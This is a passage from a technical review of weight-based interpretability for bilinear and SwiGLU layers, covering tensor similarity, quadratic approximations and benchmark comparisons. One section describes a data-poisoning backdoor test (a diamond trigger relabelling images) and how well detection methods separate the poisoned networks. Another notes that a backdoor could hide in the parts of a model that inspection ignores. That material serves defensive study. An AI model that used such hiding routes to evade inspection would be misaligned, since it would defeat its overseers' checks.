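Residual connections keep the network polynomial, since x + f(x) is a polynomial if f is. We can also include x in the bilinear tensor by writing it as the product of x and the constant in the lifted input. CompInterp, a tutorial on χ-nets, recommends treating the input and the layer's output as a sum of two tensor networks, since combining them into one often makes the structure harder to see.

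Normalisation is more difficult, but deep bilinear networks need it. Each bilinear layer without biases squares any change of scale, so doubling the input to a stack of five multiplies the output by 2³², or about 4 billion. According to the tutorial, stacking even a few layers makes training extremely unstable. Networks with many products need to normalise each input separately, because dividing all activations by the same average doesn't work when some inputs are much larger than others. The small SVHN network could use a single average for all inputs, which Dooms and colleagues folded into the weights after training.

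Transformers usually use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by the root mean square r of its entries. This is not a polynomial, because it involves a square root and a division. Riggs claims that RMSNorm can still be part of a tensor network, but leaves the explanation to forthcoming work. For bilinear MLP layers without biases, a short calculation supports him. Such a layer satisfies f(x/r) = f(x)/r², so a residual layer with a normalised input computes

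x + f(x)/r² = (r²x + f(x))/r².

The square root disappears because r² is the mean of the squared entries. The numerator is a polynomial, and the denominator is one positive number for the whole vector. Repeating the calculation for every layer gives a polynomial divided by a single number per token, but the polynomial's degree triples with each layer instead of doubling.

The same calculation doesn't work for bilinear attention. Each attended token contributes two keys and a value, so its term has a factor of 1/r³, which still contains a square root. Biases cause a similar problem in MLP layers.

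Query-key normalisation, which rescales each query and key to a standard length, also breaks the polynomial form. Riggs acknowledges that his models use it and that a small portion of each is therefore not a tensor network. He argues that this is a matter of degree, and most of the analysis may still apply, but exact statements about the whole network would need a model without this step. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* analyses a transformer that has no query-key normalisation and no normalisation between layers. The model divides its final vectors by a single number, calculated from the first token, which leaves the ranking of the predicted tokens unchanged. It has 2.9 million parameters, whereas Riggs's larger models have about 500 million. So the evidence that bilinear transformers perform well comes from models that are not exactly polynomials, and the exact analysis has so far covered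 only very small models.

Another option is to keep softmax and normalisation and let the tensor depend on the input. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes TensorLens, which represents an entire ordinary transformer as a single fourth-order tensor. Each text has its own tensor, so each tensor describes what the model does with one text and can't support claims about all inputs.

### Comparing networks by their weights

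*When Are Two Networks the Same?* introduces tensor similarity, the most developed use of whole-network tensors, to measure how closely two networks agree. Comparing the networks' outputs on a data set can miss differences that appear only on other inputs, and comparing their weight matrices entry by entry can exaggerate differences, because reordering the hidden units changes the matrices but not the function.

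Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tensors,

⟨A, B⟩ / (|A| |B|),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and |A| is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. It ranges from −1 to 1. Before comparing the tensors, the method symmetrises them, now by averaging over all orders of the input indices instead of just two. Every polynomial then has exactly one tensor. Since a cosine is 1 only when one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, a similarity of 1 means that the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, and two such networks always score 1.

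The paper also proposes a version with a clearer meaning for networks that don't match exactly. It replaces ⟨A, B⟩ with the average dot product of the two networks' outputs over random inputs, whose entries are independent standard normal variables. No sampling is necessary because the average has an exact formula. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices Q and R it is

2⟨Q, R⟩ + (sum of Q's diagonal) × (sum of R's diagonal).

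For example, the functions x₁² and x₂² have no nonzero entries in common, so their plain cosine is 0. The Gaussian version gives ⅓ because neither output is ever negative, so they partly agree.

For deep networks, a recursion computes the overlap one layer at a time. It keeps a matrix G of overlaps between the outputs of the first network's current layer and those of the second's. At the input G is the identity matrix, since each input coordinate matches only itself. If the next layers have the matrices W, V, P and W′, V′, P′, then the new G is

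P[(WGW′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGV′ᵀ) + (WGV′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGW′ᵀ)]P′ᵀ.

After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal gives ⟨A, B⟩, up to a constant that cancels in the cosine. Each layer takes a few matrix products, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth.

This speed weakens the guarantee. Averaging over all orders of the inputs would require the full tensor, so the recursion symmetrises each layer separately. A score of 1 still means that the functions are the same up to a positive factor, but networks that compute the same function can score less than 1. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in the second, while another computes x₁² and x₂² first and then multiplies them. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the recursion gives a similarity of 0, because none of the first layer's outputs overlap. (This example is a calculation from the published formulas.)

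The paper suggests using tensor similarity to help check interpretations, by testing whether a proposed decomposition computes the same thing as the original network. A high score would be strong evidence that it does. A low score for a deep network could mean that the interpretation is wrong, or only that the decomposition arranges the same computation differently.

### Four tests

The first test on SVHN used a single bilinear layer trained on the digits 0 to 4, then on one more digit at a time up to 9. After a control stage with unchanged data, the researchers removed the 9s to make the network forget them, then added them back. Tensor similarity distinguished the stages with 9s from those without, while similarity of outputs and of weight matrices showed this difference much more weakly. In the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, the network that had forgotten 9s resembled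 the earlier networks that had not yet been trained on them.

The researchers also trained a second network from a different random start. They subtracted its tensor before it learned 9s from its tensor afterwards to isolate what it had learned about them. The similarity between this difference and the first network fell when the 9s were removed and recovered when they returned. Comparing weight matrices entry by entry is unsuitable here because the two networks' hidden units need not match.

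In the modular addition experiment, comparing stages of training gave three blocks of similar networks: the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. The comparison also detected the late changes in the network's frequencies, without requiring knowledge of the waves the network uses.

The backdoor test is the most relevant to safety. The researchers added a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the SVHN training images and labelled them all 9. The trained network classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, and its test accuracy on clean images was 81%. The researchers measured how clearly each method separated the networks before and after this training by subtracting the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within each group.

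| What the method compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The best method requires knowing the trigger, which a defender wouldn't know. Tensor similarity does best among the methods that don't need the trigger, though its lead over plain weight matrices is modest. The figure for class 9 alone relies on knowing the attacker's target, but a defender could check all ten classes for an unusual change.

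This is still easier than finding a backdoor in an unfamiliar model. The comparison requires a version of the network from before the attack. Any further training also changes the tensor, and the paper doesn't report how much separation the same amount of training on clean images would produce, so we can't tell how much of the 0.24 comes from the backdoor. The similarity score also doesn't show that the trigger is a black diamond. Identifying the trigger would require decomposing the difference between the two tensors and interpreting the parts.

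The only test on a deeper network used a transformer with two bilinear attention layers and no MLP layers, trained on about 4 billion tokens of The Pile, a large collection of text. Each attention layer has degree 5, so the model has degree 25. Tensor similarity revealed distinct phases in this model's training, while the other methods separated only the earliest stages from the rest. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens also kept changing for most of training, which suggests that at least some of the later changes were real. But the paper doesn't link particular phases to particular abilities, and unlike the forgetting and backdoor tests, this test has no known change to check the result against.

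All four tests compare networks but don't explain what any network computes. They also rely on weights alone, so they count differences that may never matter on real data. Real images, such as photos of house numbers, don't look like independent Gaussian pixels. To measure how much this matters, the researchers trained small bilinear networks to pick the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of outputs on the actual data. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-largest, so many weights didn't affect the answer but still counted towards tensor similarity.

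Activations in language models may be more like the ninth case, since they vary much more in some directions than in others. High degrees make Gaussian averages even less representative. If a network of degree 25 computed x²⁵ for a single standard normal input x, inputs around seven standard deviations from zero would contribute most of its average squared output, and only about one input in 400 billion is that far out. Using the actual correlations between inputs would help, but it would also make backdoors harder to detect.

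### The explosion of terms

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already tried to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different orders. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that this quickly led to computational problems. With fifth-order terms, the expressions became so large that they were hard to evaluate efficiently, even after the team had written a lot of code to do it. Riggs agreed with a reader that the same approach would fail for bilinear transformers, because the number of polynomial terms grows exponentially.

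His alternative is to leave the polynomial in factored form. The number of terms is a poor measure of complexity, since (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₅₆)⁸ has about 500 trillion terms when multiplied out but is easy to understand as written. In the three-layer SVHN network, the polynomial for each class could have about as many terms, but ODT found only about 14 important dimensions at each connection. The expansion of a bilinear network is also exact and ends at a known degree, which is an advantage over the ordinary networks Redwood studied.

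But a bilinear network's trained weight matrices are already a factored form, and nobody can read them directly. The reply to the objection works only if we can find factors that people understand, and Greenblatt's deeper doubt is about whether we can. He thinks splitting a network into terms has some promise but is probably the wrong strategy, because it is "just not native to the way that models work". He also raises the possibility that any description simpler than the network's own mathematics would lose a lot of information. In biology, proteins and cells are natural units because their parts interact much more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris doubts that networks contain groups of activations that are separate in this way.

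Bilinear layers make this doubt easier to test, since we can calculate how much of a network's tensor a simpler description leaves out. Removing 70% of the dimensions in the SVHN classifier did not reduce its accuracy, so a much smaller description was enough. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a bilinear language model with several MLP layers. Such a model has more features, and its later layers are less likely to be nearly linear.

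## Gated layers that keep their nonlinearity

The exact methods described so far apply to networks without elementwise nonlinearities, but most current language models use SwiGLU. A SwiGLU layer is a bilinear layer with one of its two factors passed through Swish, so some of the analysis may still hold. Researchers have tried changing the model so that the exact methods apply, and have also tried analyzing the unchanged model approximately.

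### The bilinear half of the gate

ReLU(z) is the average of z and |z|. Swish(z) is z times sigmoid(z), and sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Therefore

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2,

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2).

For a whole SwiGLU layer this gives

P((Wx) ⊙ Swish(Vx)) = ½ P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) + ½ P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx) ⊙ tanh(Vx/2)).

The first term is exactly half of a bilinear layer with the same weights, so it has interaction matrices and eigenvectors as before. The second term, the remainder, contains everything the algebra doesn't cover. GELU splits in the same way.

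| z | Bilinear part, z/2 | Remainder | Swish(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | 1.93 | −0.07 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.93 | 3.93 |

At z = 0.5, the remainder is a quarter the size of the bilinear part. At z = 4, the two are almost the same size, so the remainder nearly doubles or nearly cancels the bilinear part, depending on the sign of z. With ReLU, the two parts are the same size for every z, so a ReGLU layer is never close to its bilinear part.

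For small z, the remainder is about z²/4, and a hidden unit computes roughly ½(w·x)(v·x) + ¼(w·x)(v·x)². The second term is cubic, so it contains interactions between three inputs, which a single bilinear layer can't have. When z is large in magnitude, Swish(z) is close to z if z is positive and close to 0 if z is negative. The layer then behaves like a bilinear layer with a coefficient of 1 instead of ½, in which the input determines which hidden units are switched off. ReLU units divide the input space in a similar way, but the map in each region is linear instead of quadratic.

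Which case matters depends on how large the gate inputs Vx are in trained models. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, measured them in two very small language models, with 9 million and 30 million parameters. Only 2.7% and 5.0% of gate inputs were above 0.88, the point where the remainder reaches 41% of the bilinear part, but they accounted for 49% and 55% of the sum of squares of the products (Wx) ⊙ Swish(Vx). So most hidden units are fairly close to bilinear on most inputs, but the units that contribute most to the output are not. When they removed the gate's large positive values from the trained models, the loss rose by 0.40 and 0.96.

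Models that never had such values did much better. Ge and colleagues also trained models from the start with a gate proportional to tanh(z)/cosh(z), which peaks at 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. Their losses were within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. Negating z negates this gate without changing its size, so the layer gives the same output for x and −x, as a bias-free bilinear layer does. At this tiny scale, then, models could do without the part of Swish that makes the output differ between x and −x, although a model that has learned to use that part still needs it.

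The split also has an exact meaning in terms of what the layer does. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, point out that in a SwiGLU layer f without biases, reversing the sign of x leaves the bilinear half unchanged and reverses the remainder. Hence

½[f(x) + f(−x)] = ½ P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

The eigenvectors of a SwiGLU layer therefore exactly describe the average of its responses to an input x and to −x. This has limited use, because a language model that produces the activation x on some text may never produce −x.

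### Converting a model by fine-tuning

Swish has a more general form, z · sigmoid(βz), in which β controls how sharply the gate switches. The split becomes

z · sigmoid(βz) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(βz/2).

At β = 1 this is the usual Swish, and at β = 0 the remainder is zero. Lowering β from 1 to 0 shrinks the remainder continuously without changing the bilinear half. The model has to adapt as β falls because the gate's outputs change. At z = 4 the output falls from 3.93 to 2, and at z = −4 it goes from −0.07 to −2, so previously closed units start to contribute.

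Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, which has SwiGLU layers and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained the resulting bilinear model on another 280 million. Because this text differed from TinyLlama's original training data, they also trained a second copy on it without changing β, for comparison. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 higher than the second copy's, which means that the probability it gave the correct next token was about 5% lower on geometric average.

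That gap is small for so little training. The 400 million tokens are about 0.013% of what the model had already seen, and the whole experiment ran on one graphics card. The gap was still shrinking at the end, and the researchers had tried only one schedule for β, so conversion can probably do better than 0.05. But they report only the loss and don't decompose the converted weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a converted model has the low-rank structure of models that were bilinear from the start. Most of the weights' training happened with the gate in place, which may still affect their structure.

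*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) removes nonlinearity from a trained model in a different way. It replaces 4 of the 24 MLP layers in GPT-2 Medium with a learned choice between a linear map and the nonlinear computation, which removes most of the nonlinear computation in those layers. After fine-tuning, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 17.3% lower than in the original model. Most of this improvement came from the fine-tuning, since the same amount of training without the replacement lowered perplexity by 14.8%. The result suggests that some middle layers of a trained model can lose most of their nonlinearity without raising perplexity. It is weaker evidence about bilinear conversion, because the replacement is linear, GPT-2's layers have no gates, and 20 of the 24 layers were not replaced.

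### Signed Quadratic Shrink

Instead of removing the gate's nonlinearity, one could choose a nonlinearity that disturbs the eigenvectors as little as possible. This is the aim of Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), which *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* introduces. In the version that the experiments use, it is

σ(z) = sign(z) · (|z| − c)/(1 + λ|z|), with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5.

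A bilinear unit computes a square when its two factors are equal. Squares have very small gradients for small inputs and very large ones for large inputs, and both make training harder. The denominator slows the growth, so a unit with two equal factors grows roughly in proportion to its input instead of quadratically. The constant c changes the behaviour near zero. The sign keeps the direction of the gate input, so SQS layers without biases share the bilinear layer's symmetry between x and −x.

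The paper analyzes one-layer classifiers trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by computing eigenvectors as for a bilinear layer. The leading eigenvectors look like digits and clothing. Cosine similarity to the eigenvectors of bilinear networks is above 0.95 for the most important eigenvectors and never below 0.5. The top values are higher than the 0.8 to 0.9 that Pearce and colleagues found between bilinear networks from different random starts. The much stronger input noise in the SQS experiments may have pushed all the networks towards the same patterns. The paper doesn't make the same comparison for SwiGLU, so we can't tell how much of the similarity is due to SQS.

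The more basic problem is that this decomposition ignores σ, so the eigenvectors and eigenvalues reproduce the output of the layer without σ. SQS turns a gate input of 0.5 into 0.39 (78% of the input) and a gate input of 4 into 1.33 (33%). Strongly active units therefore contribute much less than the interaction matrix implies, by an amount that varies with the input. Bounds on the error from discarding small eigenvalues also no longer hold.

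The case for SQS also depends on it outperforming a plain bilinear layer. These are the end-of-training results for two-layer networks on the images and a small four-layer transformer on TinyStories.

| Gate | MNIST loss | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | TinyStories loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGLU | 0.131 | 97.70% | 0.532 | 84.22% | 1.9021 |
| GEGLU | 0.068 | 97.89% | 0.360 | 86.81% | 1.9061 |
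| SwiGLU | 0.073 | 97.80% | 0.361 | 86.77% | 1.9042 |
| Bilinear | 0.143 | 97.80% | 0.567 | 84.61% | 1.9065 |
| SQS | 0.083 | 97.85% | 0.389 | 86.16% | 1.9020 |

On the image data, SQS has clearly lower loss than the bilinear layer, and on Fashion-MNIST it also has clearly higher accuracy. In the paper's table, GEGLU and SwiGLU both have lower final loss than SQS on MNIST. One passage in the text matches the table, but another lists SQS as having the lowest loss.

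On TinyStories, the paper claims that its gate performs best from halfway through training onward. However, its loss equals ReGLU's at the three-quarter mark and is only 0.0001 lower at the end. The losses of all five gates are within 0.0045 of each other, apparently from one run each, so the differences could easily be chance. The listed perplexities also don't match the losses (a loss of 1.902 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.7, not 7.6).

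The timing results need similar caution because they must partly reflect how well the programmers optimised each version. In the largest configuration, SQS took 16.1 milliseconds, while a layer with no activation function took 16.7 even though it does less arithmetic.

SQS trades the exactness that distinguishes bilinear layers for an improvement that has so far appeared on small images but not on text.

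### Replacing a trained layer by its best quadratic

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* derives a quadratic approximation without changing the trained network. Finding the quadratic with the smallest average squared error requires averaging terms such as σ(v·x)xᵢxⱼ over all inputs. If the inputs are normally distributed, each average reduces to one over the single number v·x. This simpler average has a formula for ReLU and GELU and is easy to compute numerically for other activation functions. The same method works for gated layers.

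If the input z to a single ReLU unit is a standard normal variable, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU(z) is about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z², which explains 97% of the variance. The best straight line explains 73%. The figures in this paragraph and the next two are illustrative calculations, not published results.

Gated units are harder to approximate with a quadratic than a plain ReLU. If w·x and v·x are independent standard normal variables, the best quadratic approximation to (w·x) Swish(v·x) is (w·x)(½ v·x + 0.21), which explains 82% of the variance. The figure for ReGLU is also 82%. The fit is worse because the extra factor w·x turns the quadratic part of the gate into a cubic term, which no quadratic can match.

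The quadratic part of this approximation is the bilinear half of the unit, and the same holds for any SwiGLU layer without biases if x and −x are equally likely. The remainder changes sign with x and quadratic terms don't, so the best fit to the remainder is linear. The method would therefore yield a linear map plus the interaction matrices we get by ignoring Swish and halving the result. This justifies the eigenvectors of a SwiGLU layer better than the average over x and −x does, as long as the layer's inputs are roughly symmetric about zero.

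The published experiments use a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained on MNIST, and don't test gated layers or transformers. The quadratic explains over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. But a quadratic already explains 97% for a single ReLU unit, so the 95% figure isn't evidence that training produced an especially simple network. Between 500 and 1,000 training steps, however, the linear approximation became much worse while the quadratic one stayed about as good, which suggests that the network was learning mostly quadratic structure then.

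The researchers also ran a causal test, removing from the test images the ten input directions that the linear approximation uses. Removing four directions brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten, out of 784, left it near chance, although people could still recognise the digits. The approximation therefore captures something that the original network relies on, even on altered images. Because the test used only the linear approximation, it gives little evidence about what the eigenvectors of the quadratic approximation add.

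Computational demands also limit the method. For d hidden units and k inputs, an approximation of degree n has dkⁿ coefficients, and *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* regards n = 2 as the highest feasible degree for large models, so the method alone can do little to improve a quadratic that fits badly. Even n = 2 was difficult on MNIST, where 784 pixels have 307,720 different products and the closed-form solution requires their covariance matrix. The researchers avoided this by assuming the pixels were independent standard normal variables, then adjusted the resulting coefficients by ordinary training on more realistic samples before testing the quadratics.

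### Comparing what a gated neuron reads and writes

We can also study the weight vectors of a SwiGLU unit directly, without a polynomial. Each unit reads two directions, w and v, and adds a multiple of the corresponding column p of P to the token's vector. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares these directions in 12 SwiGLU or GEGLU language models with up to 9 billion parameters. It sorts the units into six classes, counting two directions as related if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

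| Output p compared with w | p related to the gate direction v | p unrelated to v |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment unit strengthens a direction it detects, and a depletion unit weakens one. The conditional versions do this only when the gate also detects something else. For example, a conditional enrichment unit could strengthen the prediction "review" if the model is predicting a verb.

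In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of units write to a direction they also read, and about 50% do in layers 7 to 11. Over 80% of these are conditional enrichment units. In all 12 models, the typical similarity between p and w is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final ones. Random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions have similarities of about 0.02, so the pattern can't be chance. Few other results derived from weights alone cover every unit and hold across models from different developers.

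The classes describe how a unit changes the directions it reads, but not what those directions mean. To interpret the directions, Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights with the directions for particular tokens and searched 20 million tokens of text for the passages that activated each unit most. They chose units they expected to be interpretable, and studied six in the last layers of OLMo-7B most closely. They acknowledge that this choice could be criticized as cherry-picking. They did not test their interpretations by removing units.

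Their case studies still help to show what the nonlinearity does. In most units w and v are nearly orthogonal, yet both often point partly towards the same concept. The researchers call this "double checking", because the unit becomes strongly positive only if both readings, w·x and v·x, are positive. A bilinear unit can't do this properly, because flipping the sign of both readings leaves its output unchanged. If w·x and v·x are both 4, the SwiGLU unit gives 15.7, and if both are −4 it gives 0.3. Its bilinear half gives 8 in both cases.

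Another unit shows the opposite. It usually weakens the prediction "again", but strengthens it when "again" is already slightly present, for instance after "once". This happens because the gate input is then slightly negative, and Swish gives a small negative output where ReLU would give zero. Treating Swish as a smooth ReLU, as many researchers do, would miss this behaviour, but the bilinear half includes it. At z = −0.5, Swish gives −0.19, the bilinear half gives −0.25 and ReLU gives 0.

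Studying single hidden units makes more sense in a SwiGLU layer than in a bilinear one, where many different sets of units compute the same function. Swish acts on each gate input separately, so mixing the units as we can in a bilinear layer would generally change the output. The nonlinearity that keeps us from writing the layer exactly as a tensor also makes its hidden units better defined, though no less polysemantic.

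### Reading weights through a transcoder

Transcoders avoid both the gate and the polysemantic units by replacing the MLP layer with a wide network trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. As in a sparse autoencoder, each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. That dot product depends only on the weights.

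*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a three-step method that uses this property to describe each feature by the tokens that activate it.

1. It compares the feature's encoder direction with the vectors that the model assigns to tokens, and keeps the tokens that stand out clearly from the rest.
2. It looks for features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and adds the tokens that describe them.
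3. It runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that really activate the feature.

Requiring connections to stand out guards against interference. The last step is needed because even strong connections can be misleading. It requires running the model, though not on a data set.

WeightLens found confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-2 is the only one without gated layers, but that may not be the reason for its higher share. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect the cause is how Gemma and Llama encode token positions, and they also used a slightly lower threshold for GPT-2 in the first step. By their automatic measures, the descriptions were about as good as, or better than, those a language model writes after seeing the texts that activate a feature. They were clearer, but the features responded more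 often to things the descriptions left out.

Most features without a description depend on context. The method finds few descriptions in the middle layers of Gemma, where a feature may respond only to a specific pattern of several words. It would also miss the negation circuit in the bilinear model, because "not" activates the not-good feature only after the text describes something unpleasant. For such features, the researchers use a companion method that traces influence through attention on actual texts.

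WeightLens also analyzes the transcoder's weights rather than the model's. The transcoder was trained to imitate the layer, so it can be wrong on kinds of input that had few examples in its training data, and WeightLens does not reveal these errors. Its advantage over the polynomial methods is that researchers have already used it on gated language models with billions of parameters.

### Which model to explain

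Researchers can convert a model and analyse the new version exactly, or analyse the model people use approximately. The approximate analysis seems better for describing typical behaviour. A converted model may compute the same predictions in a different way, so its circuits are only hypotheses about the original. A quadratic that explains 82% of an original layer's output gives a developer some information about that layer itself.

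The approximations are much weaker for claims about unusual inputs, and making such claims was a main reason for reading weights. A least-squares fit is good where inputs are common but can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. The quadratic that explains 97% of the variance of a ReLU gives about 15 at z = −10, where the ReLU gives 0. An attacker looking for inputs that the explanation gets wrong would search among such unusual inputs. Exact analysis of a bilinear model avoids this weakness only if the developer also deploys that model. If the developer converts a model for inspection but deploys the original, a backdoor could depend on the part of the gate that conversion removed.

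The exact split of Swish is a compromise that needs no change to the model. The remainder of a hidden unit is at most ½|w·x||v·x| and at most ¼|w·x|(v·x)². For any input, we can therefore compute how much of a layer's output the interaction matrices account for, and exclude the inputs for which they account for too little. Whether enough inputs remain to be useful depends on how large gate inputs are in models of realistic size, and Ge and colleagues measured only models with up to 30 million parameters. The same measurements on an open model with billions of parameters would require only its weights and a sample of its activations.

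## How closely bilinear layers match the performance of other layers

Exact analysis requires a developer to train and deploy a bilinear model, and few will do so if it predicts text noticeably worse than a SwiGLU model that uses the same compute. In the published comparisons, all of which use small models, bilinear layers usually do better than ordinary MLP layers and equal SwiGLU or fall slightly behind it.

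### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison between layers can hold fixed the number of parameters, the training data, the computation or the training time. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers both have three matrices, so giving them the same width also gives them the same number of parameters and almost the same computation. With 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, the matrices in either layer take about 3.1 million multiplications per token, and SwiGLU adds only 2,048 evaluations of Swish.

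To match the parameter count of an ordinary layer, Shazeer cut the gated layer's hidden units by a third. An ordinary layer with d inputs usually has 4d hidden units, so the matching gated layer has 8d/3. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) uses this width and reports that SwiGLU lowers the loss by 1.37% relative to GELU.

Skipping this step can hide a loss of efficiency. One small experiment took a 124-million-parameter language model whose MLP layers square the output of a ReLU, and "untied" the square into a product of two ReLU branches, ReLU(Wx) ⊙ ReLU(Vx). With 3,072 hidden units in both versions, the untied layer had 50% more weights and took about 18% more time per training step, yet its loss only came close to the original's. With 2,048 hidden units, which equalises the weights, its loss was about 3.605 against 3.592. (The untied layer isn't bilinear, since it keeps the ReLUs, but it has the same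 three matrices.)

Layers with the same number of parameters can run at different speeds. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports that SwiGLU performed slightly better than GELU but ran more slowly, so the final model used GELU. The team later traced most of the slowdown to SwiGLU's narrowed width of 5,456, which doesn't divide evenly into the groups in which a GPU processes numbers, and recommended SwiGLU for future models.

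Tuning also affects the comparison. A learning rate chosen for one layer may suit another badly, and the untied layer ran in code that other people had already optimised for the original layer. A comparison with fixed settings measures how well a layer works as a drop-in replacement, which may understate how well it could work with its own tuning.

### Shazeer's results and a repetition

Shazeer trained eight versions of the same transformer, matched in parameters and computation, to fill in missing stretches of web text. He measured log-perplexity, the usual loss. Fedus, Narang and colleagues later tested the same layers in a 223-million-parameter model with all settings fixed (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). The full runs in both studies covered about 34 billion tokens. The figures after ± show the spread between repeated short runs,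 four per layer for Shazeer and five for Fedus and colleagues.

| Layer | Shazeer, 65,536 steps | Shazeer, 524,288 steps | Fedus and colleagues, 65,536 steps | Fedus and colleagues, 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 ± 0.005 | 1.677 | 2.182 ± 0.005 | 1.838 |
| GELU | 1.983 ± 0.005 | 1.679 | 2.179 ± 0.003 | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.994 ± 0.003 | 1.683 | 2.186 ± 0.003 | 1.847 |
| GLU | 1.982 ± 0.006 | 1.663 | 2.174 ± 0.003 | 1.814 |
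| Bilinear | 1.960 ± 0.005 | 1.648 | 2.149 ± 0.005 | 1.798 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 ± 0.003 | 1.645 | 2.145 ± 0.004 | 1.803 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 ± 0.004 | 1.633 | 2.130 ± 0.006 | 1.792 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 ± 0.010 | 1.636 | 2.127 ± 0.003 | 1.789 |

The bilinear layer outperforms every ungated layer in both studies, as well as the original GLU, which uses a sigmoid. It achieves 71% of the improvement from ReLU to SwiGLU in Shazeer's full runs and 82% in the full runs by Fedus and colleagues. Most of the benefit of a gated layer therefore seems to come from multiplying two linear maps, with a smaller part coming from the function σ.

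The remaining gap to SwiGLU is 0.012 in one study and 0.009 in the other, so the probability of the correct token is typically about 1% lower. Each study did its full runs only once, so we can't say much about differences of a few thousandths, such as the one between bilinear and ReGLU, whose order changes between the studies. The gap to SwiGLU is more reliable because it also appears in the short runs, where it is several times the spread in the data of Fedus and colleagues.

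Training eight times longer narrowed the gap from 0.016 to 0.012 in one study and from 0.022 to 0.009 in another. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* offers one reason training length might matter, at least when comparing gated with ungated layers. In an idealised two-layer network, the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows with a condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix that governs learning. With n training examples and d inputs, this ratio scales as n/d for ReLU and n/d² for ReGLU. Gating therefore mainly speeds up training, and the loss curves of gated and ungated models can cross, so which has the lower loss may depend on when training stops. The analysis doesn't cover bilinear layers, and two points per study are too few to tell whether the gap would keep shrinking.

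The results are noisier on language tasks after further training. These are Shazeer's scores. The last row gives the spread that an earlier team measured between runs of a similar model.

| Layer | GLUE average | SuperGLUE average | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU | 83.86 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| GLU | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
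| ReGLU | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| GEGLU | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |
| SwiGLU | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| Spread | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD tests question answering. The bilinear layer matches ReLU on GLUE, scores about halfway between ReLU and SwiGLU on SuperGLUE, and does best on SQuAD. Fedus and colleagues' bilinear model scored 75.3 on SuperGLUE, close to SwiGLU's 76.0 and well above ReLU's 71.7, but its 26.5 on English–German translation was slightly below SwiGLU's 27.0 and ReLU's 26.6.

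The two studies are not fully independent, because Shazeer co-authored the second and both followed the same training method. Fedus and colleagues found that most of the dozens of transformer modifications they tried brought no real improvement, and that many of the successful ones came from the codebase they were using. They recommend testing any change in several unrelated codebases.

### Equal data and equal time

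Pearce and colleagues provide one such test. They trained six-layer TinyStories models with three kinds of MLP layer and compared the losses twice.

| Held fixed | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

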